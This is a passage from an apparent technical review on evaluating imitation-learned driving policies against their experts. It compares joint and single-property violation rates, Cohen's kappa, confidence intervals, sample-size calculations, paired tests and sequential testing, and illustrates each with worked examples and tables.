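The remaining explanation is too few examples, which Shah and colleagues suspected when their learners failed to reproduce rare hard stops. The relevant count is the number of examples that enter the training formula. Kieto balanced the recordings between left turns, right turns and driving straight on, yet 89% of the short windows used for training showed straight driving and only 2% included any braking. Weighting can reduce the effective number further. The training of Zimmerlin and colleagues' student originally gave braking a low weight because the braking category, which included long waits at red lights as well as emergency stops, was the most common speed category. Removing the weights raised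 the student's driving score from 82 to 85 on a set of short routes.

The variety of the training recordings can matter more than their number. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved a construction site to the opposite lane, their student still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones but left the warning sign, it drove straight at the sign. More recordings of the same construction site would not correct either mistake. They also retrained the student without recordings from the town that contains the validation routes, repeating other recordings to keep the dataset the same size, and its score fell from 28.6 to 13.4.

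Some failures have more than one cause. In one of Zimmerlin and colleagues' night scenes, the student hit a pedestrian who was barely visible until the headlights reached them. The researchers attributed the collision to the student being in a situation outside its training data, since the expert would have braked earlier. But the expert would have braked earlier because it had the pedestrian's position even in the dark. If the student took over just before the expert would have braked, it would presumably still fail, which suggests that it also lacked information the expert had. DAgger might still help, because the expert would label the late, fast approach with hard braking, an example missing from its own driving.

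## When single-property scores and joint scores disagree

Two drivers can have identical violation rates for every property and still behave quite differently, because the rates leave out where the violations happened and which other properties the same runs violated. An engineer who compares only the rates would find no gap to investigate.

### Three disagreements

Suppose that an expert and a learner drive the same 100 scenarios. Each collides in ten, but never in the same ones:

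| | Learner collides | Learner does not collide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert collides | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expert does not collide | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The learner reproduced none of the expert's collisions, even though the rate gap is zero and the match rate is 80%. Perhaps the expert misjudges gaps when turning left and the learner reacts late when a car cuts in. An instructor who used this learner as a copy of the expert would choose the wrong situations to practise.

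Now add a second property, no hard braking. Both drivers violate each property in ten scenarios, but the expert's violations coincide and the learner's do not:

| Outcome | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing violated | 90 | 80 |
| Collision only | 0 | 10 |
| Hard braking only | 0 | 10 |
| Collision and hard braking | 10 | 0 |
| Collision rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hard-braking rate | 10% | 10% |

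The learner crashes as often as the expert and brakes hard as often, but only 80% of its runs are free of violations, compared with 90% of the expert's. The expert brakes hard before every crash, while the learner brakes hard only in runs where it doesn't crash. The learner therefore probably hits things at higher speed, which comparing the two rates separately would miss.

The third disagreement needs more properties. Suppose that there are ten, and that the learner matches the expert on each of them in 97 of 100 scenarios. That makes 30 mismatches in total, and the joint match rate depends on how they fall:

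| Where the mismatches fall | Scenarios with a mismatch | Joint match rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ten properties mismatch in the same three scenarios | 3 | 97% |
| Each property's mismatches fall independently | About 26 | About 74% |
| No two mismatches share a scenario | 30 | 70% |

A report that listed only the ten match rates would show 97% for each property, although the learner might differ from the expert in almost a third of scenarios.

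### The limits on a joint match rate

The two drivers have the same joint outcome in a scenario only if they match on every property. A mismatch on any one property is therefore also a joint mismatch, so the joint match rate can't exceed the lowest single-property match rate.

The lower limit comes from counting. Each scenario with different joint outcomes contains at least one mismatch, so there can't be more such scenarios than mismatches. Together,

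$$1-\sum_p\big(1-M(p)\big)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min_p M(p)$$

If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero. In the first section's ten invented scenarios, the match rate was 80% for both collisions and braking, which allows a joint match rate between 60% and 80%. The actual joint rate was 60%, because no scenario had a mismatch on both. The lower limit falls with every added property. With 19 properties, the number of objectives in ScenicRules, a 97% match rate on each would guarantee a joint match rate of only 43%.

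A version of this appears in multi-label classification, in which a program attaches several labels to each item. Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, compare the average share of wrong labels with the share of items with at least one wrong label. They show that the second is at least as large as the first and at most *c* times as large, where *c* is the number of labels. The worst single match rate gives a tighter lower limit on joint mismatch than the average match rate does. If one property mismatches in 20% of scenarios and nine others never do, the average mismatch is 2%, so Wu and Zhu's limits allow a joint mismatch anywhere from 2% to 20%. The separate match rates show that it is exactly 20%.

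Wu and Zhu also explain why classifiers trained to get individual labels right often do well on the whole set when there are few labels. That would favour training a driving policy one property at a time when there are three properties, and less so when there are fifty. However, their proofs cover a family of classifiers that label each item independently, whereas a driving policy's errors affect the situations it faces next.

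Joint results determine single-property rates, but the reverse is not true. If $S(\varphi)$ is the share of a driver's runs with joint outcome $\varphi$, the driver's violation rate for *p* is the sum of the shares that include a violation of *p*:

$$V(p)=\sum_{\varphi\,:\,p\text{ violated}}S(\varphi)$$

Two drivers with the same share of every joint outcome must therefore have the same rate for every property. Equal rates don't guarantee equal joint shares, as shown by the expert and learner whose hard stops and collisions overlapped to different extents. Equal joint shares also don't guarantee that two drivers behave the same way in each scenario. The two drivers who collided in different scenarios had equal joint shares, with 90 clean runs and ten collisions each.

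A high match rate does limit the rate gap, because each mismatch changes the difference between the two drivers' violation counts by only one:

$$|\Delta(p)|\;\le\;1-M(p)\;\le\;1-J$$

With a joint match rate of 95%, the learner's and expert's violation rates for any single property can differ by at most five percentage points. This is reassuring for a property that the expert violates in 40% of runs, but much less so for one that the expert violates in 1%, because the learner could violate it in 6%, six times as often.

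### Which rates the intersection table leaves open

Shah and colleagues' intersection table leaves the SGDA learner's collision rate and its rates for the other two properties uncertain, because it omits what the learner did in the runs that didn't match.

With the human-trained expert, both drivers braked hard in about 79 of the matched runs, so the learner braked hard in at least 79 of the 500 runs. It could also have done so in any of the 119 unmatched runs, for a maximum of 198. The same calculation for all three properties gives these ranges:

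| Property violated | Expert's rate | SGDA learner's rate | Expert's violations that the learner repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 35% | 22–46% | 64–100% |
| Complete halt | 49% | 32–55% | 65–100% |
| Hard braking | 29% | 16–40% | 54–100% |

Each of the three rate gaps could be positive or negative. The single-property match rates are also uncertain, but each is at least 76%, the joint match rate, and at least one is 92% or lower, because the 119 unmatched runs contain at least 119 mismatches across the three properties.

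The experiment with different braking thresholds does not give the missing braking rate either, because the researchers did not count the learner's hard stops in runs where the expert stayed below the threshold. A 64-cell table of the expert's eight outcomes against the learner's eight would answer all of these questions. The researchers must already have had the data for it, since they compared the two outcomes run by run.

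### How the mix of scenarios changes the ranking

A joint match rate also depends on how often the expert violates no property at all. In the test with the human-trained expert, this was true of only 39% of the expert's runs, because another car kept rushing through the junction and the test included extra runs with rare outcomes. The share would be much larger in ordinary driving.

If *w* is the share of clean expert runs, the joint match rate is

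$$J=w\,M_{\text{clean}}+(1-w)\,M_{\text{violation}}$$

The SGDA learner matched 94% of clean runs and 64.7% of runs with at least one violation. If 90% of runs were clean, its joint match rate would be 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 64.7%, or about 91%. The single-specification learner matched 97% and 49.6%, which gives about 92%. The two change places:

| Clean expert runs | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform | A learner that violates nothing |
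|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (published test) | 76.2% | 66.4% | 68.3% | 61.3% | 39.4% |
| 90% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 93.7% | 95.5% | 96.5% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

The order of SGDA and single specification reverses once about 83% of the expert's runs are free of violations. At 99%, SGDA is last and a learner that never violates any property is far ahead, although that learner would be useless for studying the expert's mistakes.

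The autopilot results are just as sensitive. With 90% clean runs, SGDA would still lead when the autopilot drove straight, at 88%, but it would be last on both turns. A learner with no violations would outscore all 12 learners trained on the autopilot.

This calculation holds the match rate for each outcome constant and changes only how often the outcomes occur. A real test with more clean runs would probably include many junctions with no other car nearby, and every learner might handle those correctly. SGDA's disadvantage on clean runs could then shrink or disappear. The disadvantage is already small, at about six of 197 runs (94% versus 97%).

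SGDA's advantage is larger and more consistent on runs with violations. It matched more of them than any other method in all four experiments, by 11 to 22 points. These figures depend on the mix of violations but not on the share of clean runs. An engineer who wants to predict how often a copy will behave like its expert in everyday traffic should weight the outcomes by how often they occur there. An instructor studying a student's errors will learn more from the separate rows than from that weighted average.

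### Why rare violations produce high match rates

Suppose an expert collides in one of 1,000 scenarios. A learner that never collides matches the expert in 99.9% of them. A learner that collides in ten scenarios, but not the one where the expert does, still matches it in 98.9%. In both cases, all of the agreement comes from scenarios where neither policy collides.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, describe the same problem among doctors looking for a rare condition. They split the match rate into two parts:

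$$M=\bar V A_1+(1-\bar V)A_0$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average of the two violation rates. $A_1$ measures agreement on violations: twice the number of shared violations, divided by the two drivers' combined total. $A_0$ is the same fraction for runs without a violation. For the two drivers who collided in different scenarios, $A_1$ is zero and $A_0$ is 89%. Since $A_0$ has a weight of 0.9, the match rate is 80%. Average error over many labels has the same weakness. According to *A Flexible Class of Dependence-aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020), it is often close to zero because few labels apply to any one item.

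One remedy is to look only at scenarios with violations. The conditional match rate for the expert's violations is the share of them that the learner repeated. This rate needs to be reported with the share of the learner's violations that the expert also committed, because a learner that crashed in every scenario would score 100% on the first rate.

The Jaccard coefficient combines the two directions into a single number. It divides the number of scenarios in which both drivers committed a violation by the number in which at least one did. SGDA's selection weight is 1 minus this coefficient, calculated for a joint outcome instead of a single property.

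### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa takes a different approach and subtracts the agreement that two unrelated drivers with the same violation rates would have reached anyway. If they placed their violations independently, their expected match rate would be

$$M_{\text{chance}}=V_EV_L+(1-V_E)(1-V_L)$$

and kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the real drivers cover:

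$$\kappa=\frac{M-M_{\text{chance}}}{1-M_{\text{chance}}}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used kappa to test whether people and image-recognition networks misclassify the same pictures. They point out that two systems can make the same number of errors on entirely different inputs. In driving, violations take the place of misclassifications.

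The table applies all of these measures to an expert that collides in ten of 100 scenarios and six possible learners:

| Learner collides in | Rate gap (points) | Match rate | Expert's collisions that the learner repeats | Learner's collisions that the expert shares | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 of the same and no others | −5 | 95% | 50% | 100% | 0.64 |
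| 5 of the same and 5 others | 0 | 90% | 50% | 50% | 0.44 |
| None | −10 | 90% | 0% | Undefined | 0.00 |
| The same 10 and 20 others | +20 | 80% | 100% | 33% | 0.41 |
| 10 others | 0 | 80% | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |

The learner that repeats half of the expert's collisions and the one that never collides both have a match rate of 90%, but their kappa scores differ. The last learner's score is negative because it matches the expert less often than the 82% expected from unrelated drivers. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a similar example, in which two observers often agree on one of the two possible answers but never on the other, and kappa is negative.

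Kappa can't replace the rate gap, because it gives nearly the same score to a learner that collides as often as the expert (0.44) and one that collides three times as often (0.41). The learner with half the expert's collisions scores only 0.64, even though the expert shared every collision it had, and this is the highest score possible at that collision rate. Optimising kappa would therefore penalise a policy meant for the road for crashing less often than its expert.

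Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa, when the two violation rates are equal, as the share of outcomes that the learner would have to copy from the expert if it drew the rest at random with the same violation rate. A learner that copied 44% of outcomes and collided at random in 10% of the rest would collide in about half of the scenarios where the expert does, as in the table.

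When the rates differ, this simple reading fails, and Klein and colleagues recommend testing on a set in which the reference makes errors half the time. In driving, researchers could choose scenarios so that the expert violates the property in half of them. Chance agreement is then 50% whatever the learner's violation rate, and kappa becomes

$$\kappa=M_1+M_0-1$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the match rates when the expert violated and satisfied the property. A test set like this gives no estimate of how often violations happen in ordinary driving, so a separate test has to supply the rate gap.

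Without such balancing, kappa depends heavily on how common the violation is. A match rate of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80 if each driver violates the property in half of scenarios, 0.44 if each does so in 10%, and −0.05 if each does so in 5%. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, found the same effect when two examiners judged whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data to split the agreements almost evenly between passes and failures, keeping agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77.

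Kowalska and colleagues warn against comparing kappas from studies with different rates. But when violations are rare, a low kappa is often informative. The examiners agreed on only one of the eight eyes that either of them failed.

Critics also object to how kappa defines chance agreement. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* summarises the argument that people who agree on the common answer may be correctly recognising common cases, a skill that kappa discounts as chance. Two drivers who both avoid a crash are usually steering competently, so it would be odd to call their agreement luck. The objection matters if kappa is meant to measure overall similarity, but less if it is meant to check whether a learner commits violations in the same scenarios as the expert.

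A positive kappa doesn't prove imitation either. Suppose half of the scenarios are safe and the other half give any driver a 20% chance of crashing. Two unrelated drivers would each crash in 10% of all scenarios and have a kappa of 0.11, because both crash only in the dangerous half. Lane keeping in NAVSIM has the same problem. The figures for GTRS-Dense give a kappa of about 0.75, but a badly drawn centre line would make both the human and the learner fail. Comparing the learner with others trained on a different expert would help separate copying from shared difficulty.

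Researchers also need to know how high kappa could reasonably be. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a comparison of people and models answering questions about images, the best models reached a kappa of about 0.4 against the human consensus. Individual people reached only 0.63 against the other participants in one viewing condition. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, kappas between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. To measure how consistent a driving expert is, researchers could run a human expert, or a program with some randomness, through each scenario twice. If the expert repeats only half of its own collisions, researchers shouldn't expect its learner to repeat all of them.

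### Choosing a score

The right score depends on what the engineer needs to know:

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| Does the learner violate this property more often than the expert? | Rate gap |
| Do its violations occur together as often as the expert's do? | Shares of each joint outcome |
| Does it repeat the expert's violations? | Conditional match rate, expert violated |
| Are its own violations ones that the expert also commits? | Conditional match rate, learner violated |
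| Do the violations overlap more than the rates alone would predict? | Kappa |
| How often does it have exactly the same outcome as the expert? | Joint match rate, for a stated mix of scenarios |
| How often does it add a violation? | Share of scenarios where only the learner violated |

For any one property, you can calculate every score that doesn't involve joint outcomes from four counts: how many times both drivers violated the property, only the expert did, only the learner did, and neither did. Without matched scenarios, a simulator can't produce these counts, but it can still produce both drivers' violation rates and the shares of joint outcomes.

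The six evaluations made different choices:

| Evaluation | Main comparison with the expert | Compares outcomes in the same scenario? | Detects which violations occur together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGDA's intersection | Joint match rate | Yes | Yes |
| RAIL's highway | Rate of each event | No | No |
| NeuralNDE's roundabout | Crash rate, types and severities | No | No |
| Waymo's challenge | Likelihood of each recorded feature | Yes | No |
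| NAVSIM v2 | Component scores, excusing the human's failures | Yes | Partly |
| CARLA's routes | Infractions per kilometre and driving score | No | Partly |

SGDA is the only one whose main score requires the learner to match several properties at once, which suits the study of a particular driver's mistakes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues wanted realistic traffic, for which overall rates are a reasonable place to start. However, RAIL's training applies only the largest penalty at any moment. A car that is braking hard when it collides incurs only the collision penalty for that moment, whereas a car that brakes hard first and collides later incurs both. The separate event rates wouldn't show whether this rule changed how often learned drivers are braking hard when they crash.

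Yan and colleagues compare crash types and severities as two separate distributions. A simulator could match both and still assign injuries to the wrong types of crash. They also show three simulated crashes beside recorded ones, including a sideswipe caused by improper lane use. The simulated crashes look plausible, but three pairs are too few to establish how often each type leads to injury. A table of severity within each crash type would show this, although the police records contain only 22 injury crashes, so some cells would be nearly empty.

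Waymo's score rewards a model for putting violations in the right scenarios, but it treats each feature separately. If a model collides in 16 of its 32 runs and leaves the road in 16, it gets the same score whether the two violations happen in the same runs or in different ones.

In NAVSIM, a zero on any multiplier reduces a scene's whole score to zero, so a second serious violation in the same scene doesn't lower the score further. A learner that concentrates its mistakes in a few scenes therefore scores higher than one that spreads the same number over many. Cao and colleagues added a filter that removes the penalty for violations the human also committed, so the combined score isn't a joint match rate. The combined score can also stay almost constant while its components move in opposite directions, as lane keeping and comfort did when Guo and colleagues restored the training labels.

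CARLA avoids that problem by reporting a separate rate for each type of infraction, but a rate per kilometre doesn't show whether the student's collisions happened where the expert's did. Researchers could run both drivers from the same starting conditions and record the four counts for each hazard. They would first have to decide how to count a hazard that the student never reached.

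## How many runs it takes to compare rare violations

Nearly every run will usually fall under just one of those four counts, the one for runs in which neither driver committed a violation. The comparison then depends on a handful of events, and their number can vary a lot by chance.

### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a learner matches its expert in none of 20 runs. If its true match rate were *p*, the probability of that result would be $(1-p)^{20}$, which is 36% if *p* is 5%, 12% if it is 10% and 2.5% if it is 16.8%. The exact two-sided 95% confidence interval includes every match rate for which this probability is at least 2.5%, so it runs from zero to about 17%. Over many experiments, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

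Engineers often want to know only how high a violation rate could be. After *N* runs without a violation, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate *p* solves $(1-p)^N=0.05$, which gives roughly $3/N$, known as the rule of three. 500 runs without a violation are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%. A driver that collides once in 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of completing 500 runs without a collision, and one that collides twice as often has a 37% chance.

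Shah and colleagues had only 20 test runs for three of the expert's eight joint outcomes at the intersection. The table gives the number of runs that each learner matched, with exact 95% intervals for the match rate:

| Expert's joint outcome | SGDA | Individual properties | Single specification | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking only | 10 (27–73%) | 8 (19–64%) | 0 (0–17%) | 0 (0–17%) |
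| Collision only | 19 (75–99.9%) | 17 (62–97%) | 14 (46–88%) | 10 (27–73%) |
| Collision and hard braking | 9 (23–68%) | 0 (0–17%) | 0 (0–17%) | 0 (0–17%) |

The SGDA learner may reproduce anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds of the expert's collisions with hard braking, but this interval lies entirely above those of the other three learners. For hard braking alone, 20 runs are not enough to distinguish SGDA from the learner trained on individual properties.

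### How many runs reveal a doubling

Suppose that the expert's true violation rate is $p_E$, the learner's is $p_L$, and each drives *N* runs in its own random scenarios. The standard error of the measured rate gap is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_E(1-p_E)+p_L(1-p_L)}{N}}$$

A two-sided test with a 5% error rate reports a difference when the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Because the measured gap varies around the true one, the true gap must be larger than that for the test to detect it reliably. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detection, it must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *N* gives

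$$N=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_E(1-p_E)+p_L(1-p_L)\big]}{(p_L-p_E)^2}$$

If the expert violates a property once in 1,000 runs and the learner twice, detecting the difference takes about 23,500 runs of each. In that many runs, the expert would commit about 24 violations and the learner about 47. Detecting a doubling takes roughly the same number of violations however rare they are, so halving both rates roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

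Published comparisons often have fewer events than this. *MOVER (2026)*, a paper on a driving model, compares two versions of its planner on 5,119 recorded moments and checks each plan for a collision after one, two and three seconds. One version collided in 29 of the 15,357 checks and the other in 18, which is 38% fewer. If both were equally likely to collide, each of the 47 collisions could have come from either version with equal chance, like a coin toss, and 47 tosses split at least this unevenly 14% of the time (p = 0.14). The paper therefore describes the difference as unresolved.

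### Why finding no difference does not show a match

A test can find no significant difference between two drivers because they are alike or because it had too few runs. If the expert violates a property once per 1,000 runs on average and the learner twice, an exact test with 1,000 runs from each has less than a 1% chance of detecting the difference.

The same problem affects common events. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) tested a robot that had to put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 59% of 100 trials in one setting and 68% in another, and none of their statistical tests found a significant difference. They warned against concluding that the settings made no difference, and calculated that confirming a true gap of that size would take about 500 trials in each setting.

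Showing that the learner matches the expert requires an equivalence test. The engineer first chooses a margin, the largest gap between their violation rates that would not matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the learner's rate is higher than the expert's by at least the margin, or lower by at least the margin. If both possibilities are rejected at the 5% level, the engineer can claim a match within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin.

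Suppose that both drivers really do commit one violation per 1,000 runs and the margin is half that rate, or 0.5 per 1,000. To pass both tests 80% of the time, each must pass about 90% of the time, so the multipliers are 1.645 for the 5% error rate and 1.28 for the power:

$$N=\frac{(1.645+1.28)^2\times 2\times 0.001\times 0.999}{0.0005^2}\approx 68{,}000$$

The requirements per policy at other rates are:

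| Expert's violation rate | Detect a learner with twice the rate | Detect a learner with 1.5 times the rate | Show a match within half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 680 | 620 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 7,700 | 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 23,500 | 78,000 | 68,000 |
| 0.01% | 235,000 | 785,000 | 685,000 |

A simulated human has to pass both one-sided tests, because crashing too rarely is also a fault. A policy meant for the road usually needs to pass only the test that rules out too high a collision rate. With the same margin and equal true rates, this test takes about 49,000 runs per policy. If the learner's true rate is half the expert's, about 9,300 are enough, because the learner is much further from the limit.

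Engineers should justify the margin by the policy's intended use and set it before they see the results, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can make almost any learner pass.

### Driving the same scenarios

If the expert and the learner drive the same $N$ scenarios, those where they had the same outcome don't affect the gap between their violation rates. If only the expert violated the property in *b* scenarios and only the learner did in *c*, the gap is $(c-b)/N$. McNemar's test uses only these $b+c$ disagreements. If the two drivers have equal violation rates, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, so *b* and *c* should differ no more than the numbers of heads and tails in $b+c$ fair coin tosses.

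Suppose the expert collides in 10 of 1,000 scenarios and the learner in 20. If the learner collides in all 10 of the scenarios where the expert does, they disagree in 10 scenarios, the learner collides in all of these, and p = 0.002. If it collides in none of the expert's 10, they disagree in 30 scenarios, with the learner colliding in 20 and the expert in 10, and p = 0.10. The collision rates are the same in both cases, but the difference between them is significant only in the first.

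Pairing therefore saves the most runs when the learner repeats many of its expert's violations. The table's figures are for an assumed expert rate of one violation per 1,000 runs. The learner's rate is two per 1,000 in the middle column and one per 1,000 in the last.

| Share of the expert's violations that the learner repeats | Scenarios needed to detect the doubling | Scenarios needed to show a match within 0.5 per 1,000 |
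|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 23,500 | 68,000 |
| Half | 15,700 | 34,000 |
| All | 7,800 | About 6,000 |

The last entry uses the rule of three. If the drivers never disagree in 6,000 scenarios, the true share of disagreements is probably below 0.05%, and the gap between their violation rates cannot be larger than that share.

Papers often publish only totals, which don't show whether two versions failed in the same cases. Both versions in *MOVER* planned from the same recorded moments, so the p-value of 0.14 may be too high. If all 18 collisions of one version were also among the 29 of the other, the versions would differ in 11 moments, with only the second version colliding in each, and p would be about 0.001.

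Shah and colleagues published enough detail to limit how much the overlap between two learners' matched runs could vary. SGDA matched the expert in about 381 of 500 runs, and its closest competitor, the single-specification learner, in about 341. The counts for each joint outcome allow at most 52 runs that the competitor matched and SGDA missed. Even in that worst case, SGDA would have matched 92 runs that the competitor missed, giving a p-value of about 0.001. So 500 scenarios were enough to show that this SGDA learner matched its expert more often than this competitor did, for that mix of outcomes.

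Pairing works less well when the same scenario can produce different outcomes. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same traffic seed, the number that fixes the simulator's random choices. They got two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. In such cases, the car would collide in every run or in none, but later violations might vary. McNemar's test remains valid, but random differences add disagreements, so the engineer needs more scenarios. Instead of pairing runs, Bulat and colleagues treat each one as an independent sample and combine the runs from different seeds.

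### When the expert's own rate is uncertain

Researchers can generate more runs by a learner, but recordings of a human expert are usually fixed in number. A comparison must therefore account for uncertainty in the expert's rate as well as the learner's. If the expert committed ten violations in 10,000 recorded runs, the measured rate is 1 per 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. A learner with a true rate of 1.5 per 1,000 could be better or worse than this expert.

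With separate numbers of runs for the expert and the learner, the standard error becomes

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_E(1-p_E)}{N_E}+\frac{p_L(1-p_L)}{N_L}}$$

Adding learner runs shrinks only the second term. With 10,000 expert runs, detecting a learner with twice this expert's rate at 80% power takes about 73,000 learner runs, three times the 23,500 needed when both drivers have the same number of runs. With fewer than about 7,800 expert runs, no number of learner runs would give that power.

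For the same reason, simulating NeuralNDE's roundabout for longer would hardly have improved the comparison with its 14 real crashes.

### Repeated training and related runs

Testing one trained policy shows how that policy behaves, but more runs of it don't show whether the training method usually produces such policies. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving (2019)* found that cloned drivers' test scores varied widely with the network's random starting values and the order of the training examples.

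Suppose a method produces learners that average two violations per 1,000 runs, but the true rate varies between learners with a standard deviation of 0.5. Testing one learner for 23,500 runs gives a standard error of about 0.58 for the method's average rate, and even unlimited runs would only reduce it to 0.5. Dividing the 23,500 runs equally among five learners reduces it to about 0.37.

Few papers train enough learners for a strong conclusion. The driving model in *MOVER* completed more of 220 CARLA routes than a simpler version in all three pairs of training runs. But three coin tosses all land the same way a quarter of the time, so a test that only counts wins cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25. At least six pairs, all with the same winner, are needed for p to fall below 0.05. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL (2026)* has the same problem, with three unpaired training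 runs per method. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the one-sided p-value is 0.05. The paper relies on the size of the differences and their intervals instead of a verdict of significant or not.

Related runs also provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of a lane and tested the rule-based CARLA expert at 12 depths with three traffic seeds each. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, as did two policies trained on its driving. If the 36 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the expert's collision rate would be 90 to 100%. But the depths differed by only 19 centimetres, so the runs nearly repeat one scenario. In another test, a vending machine left about eight metres of free road, and the expert passed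 it cleanly in all three runs.

When runs come in equal groups, such as several scenes from each driving log, a standard correction divides the number of runs by

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of runs per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. With 100 logs of 235 runs each and a correlation of only 0.01, the divisor is 3.34, and 23,500 runs carry about as much information as 7,000 independent ones.

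Researchers can avoid estimating the correlation with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole logs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate gap for each draw. The spread of the results reflects the differences between logs. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, used both scene and log bootstraps for driving models on NAVSIM. When they compared two versions of DiffusionDrive, the gain of 0.029 on the benchmark's original score met their statistical criteria, but the gain of 0.003 on the extended score did not.

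### Several properties at once

Testing ten properties at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent and the learner's rates all equal the expert's. An engineer who looks through the list for any difference therefore needs a correction. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.5%. Holm's method also uses 0.5% for the smallest p-value, but then uses 5%/9 for the next, 5%/8 for the one after that, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It detects at least as many differences as Bonferroni's with the same overall error rate. Zhu and colleagues applied it to groups of tests fixed in advance.

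*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations (2025)* compares pairs of policies on the same 1,000 scenarios without correcting for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that each comparison answers a distinct question. This is reasonable if readers consider each result separately, but not if someone picks out the significant results and presents them as evidence that the method works.

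A claim that the learner matches the expert on all ten properties needs no correction for multiple testing if all ten equivalence tests must pass. If the claim is false, the rate gap for at least one property reaches the margin. The claim would then be accepted only if that property's test passed wrongly, which happens at most 5% of the time. Snyder and colleagues applied Bonferroni's correction to a claim of this form, that one robot policy was better than another on all three tasks. They tested each task at 1% and reported an overall error rate of 3%, but their results support a rate of 1%.

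The difficulty is passing every test. With 80% power for each property, ten independent tests would all succeed only 11% of the time, even for a perfect match. The table shows the runs needed for 80% power if the expert commits one violation of each property per 1,000 runs:

| Claim | Correction needed? | Runs per policy |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's rate for one chosen property is different, when it is really double | No | 23,500 |
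| The same, for any one of ten properties | Yes | 40,000 |
| The learner matches on one chosen property, within half the expert's rate | No | 68,000 |
| The learner matches on all ten, within half the expert's rate | No | 124,000 |

Joint outcomes are a worse problem because ten properties, each satisfied or violated, have 1,024 possible combinations. Suppose a driver violates each property independently in 1% of runs. Of 23,500 runs, about 21,250 would be clean, and each of the ten outcomes with a single violation would occur about 215 times. Each of the 45 outcomes with two violations would occur about twice. The other 968 outcomes combined would occur about three times.

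Bonferroni's correction for 1,024 tests is a minor obstacle by comparison, since it would roughly triple the runs needed for any one outcome. Comparing a few combinations chosen in advance, such as a collision with hard braking, is more practical. The joint match rate is also a single number, so it needs no correction, but it does not show which outcomes differ.

### Stopping a test early

All the run counts above assume that the number of runs is fixed in advance. Engineers tend to look at results as they arrive, but stopping an ordinary test as soon as it becomes significant produces too many false alarms. With ten evenly spaced checks, a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of about 19%.

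Sequential tests let an evaluator check the results repeatedly as runs accumulate. Snyder and colleagues developed one called STEP for comparing two policies when each run has a yes/no result. The evaluator sets the permitted error rate and the maximum number of runs. Before the first run, the software computes which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each point, to keep the total risk of a wrong decision within that error rate. After each pair of runs, the evaluator either declares a winner or continues.

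The researchers report savings of up to 32% compared with earlier sequential tests. For the claim about three simulated robot tasks, STEP needed 392 runs per policy, while two older methods needed 554 and 578. A fixed plan would have used 1,500. One task, with success rates of 0% and 3%, was fairly close to a comparison of rare events. STEP needed 225 runs for it, compared with 329 and 417 for the older methods. But 3% is 30 times the violation rate in the main example, and the experiments allowed at most 500 runs per task, so the same percentage saving may not hold for a test of 23,500 runs.

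Stopping early saves the most runs when the difference between the policies is larger than expected. An engineer might plan 23,500 runs per policy to detect a doubling of the expert's rate of one violation per 1,000 runs. If the learner actually commits ten per 1,000, a fixed-size test designed for that difference would need only about 1,100 runs per policy, so the engineer could stop long before completing the planned runs.

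A 2026 extension, N-SCORE, also handles graded results. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Beyond Binary Success*. It keeps a running measure of evidence *X* that starts at 1. If $r_L$ and $r_E$ are the learner's and expert's results in the latest pair of runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, the update is

$$X_{\text{new}}=\big(1+\xi\,(r_L-r_E)\big)\,X_{\text{old}}$$

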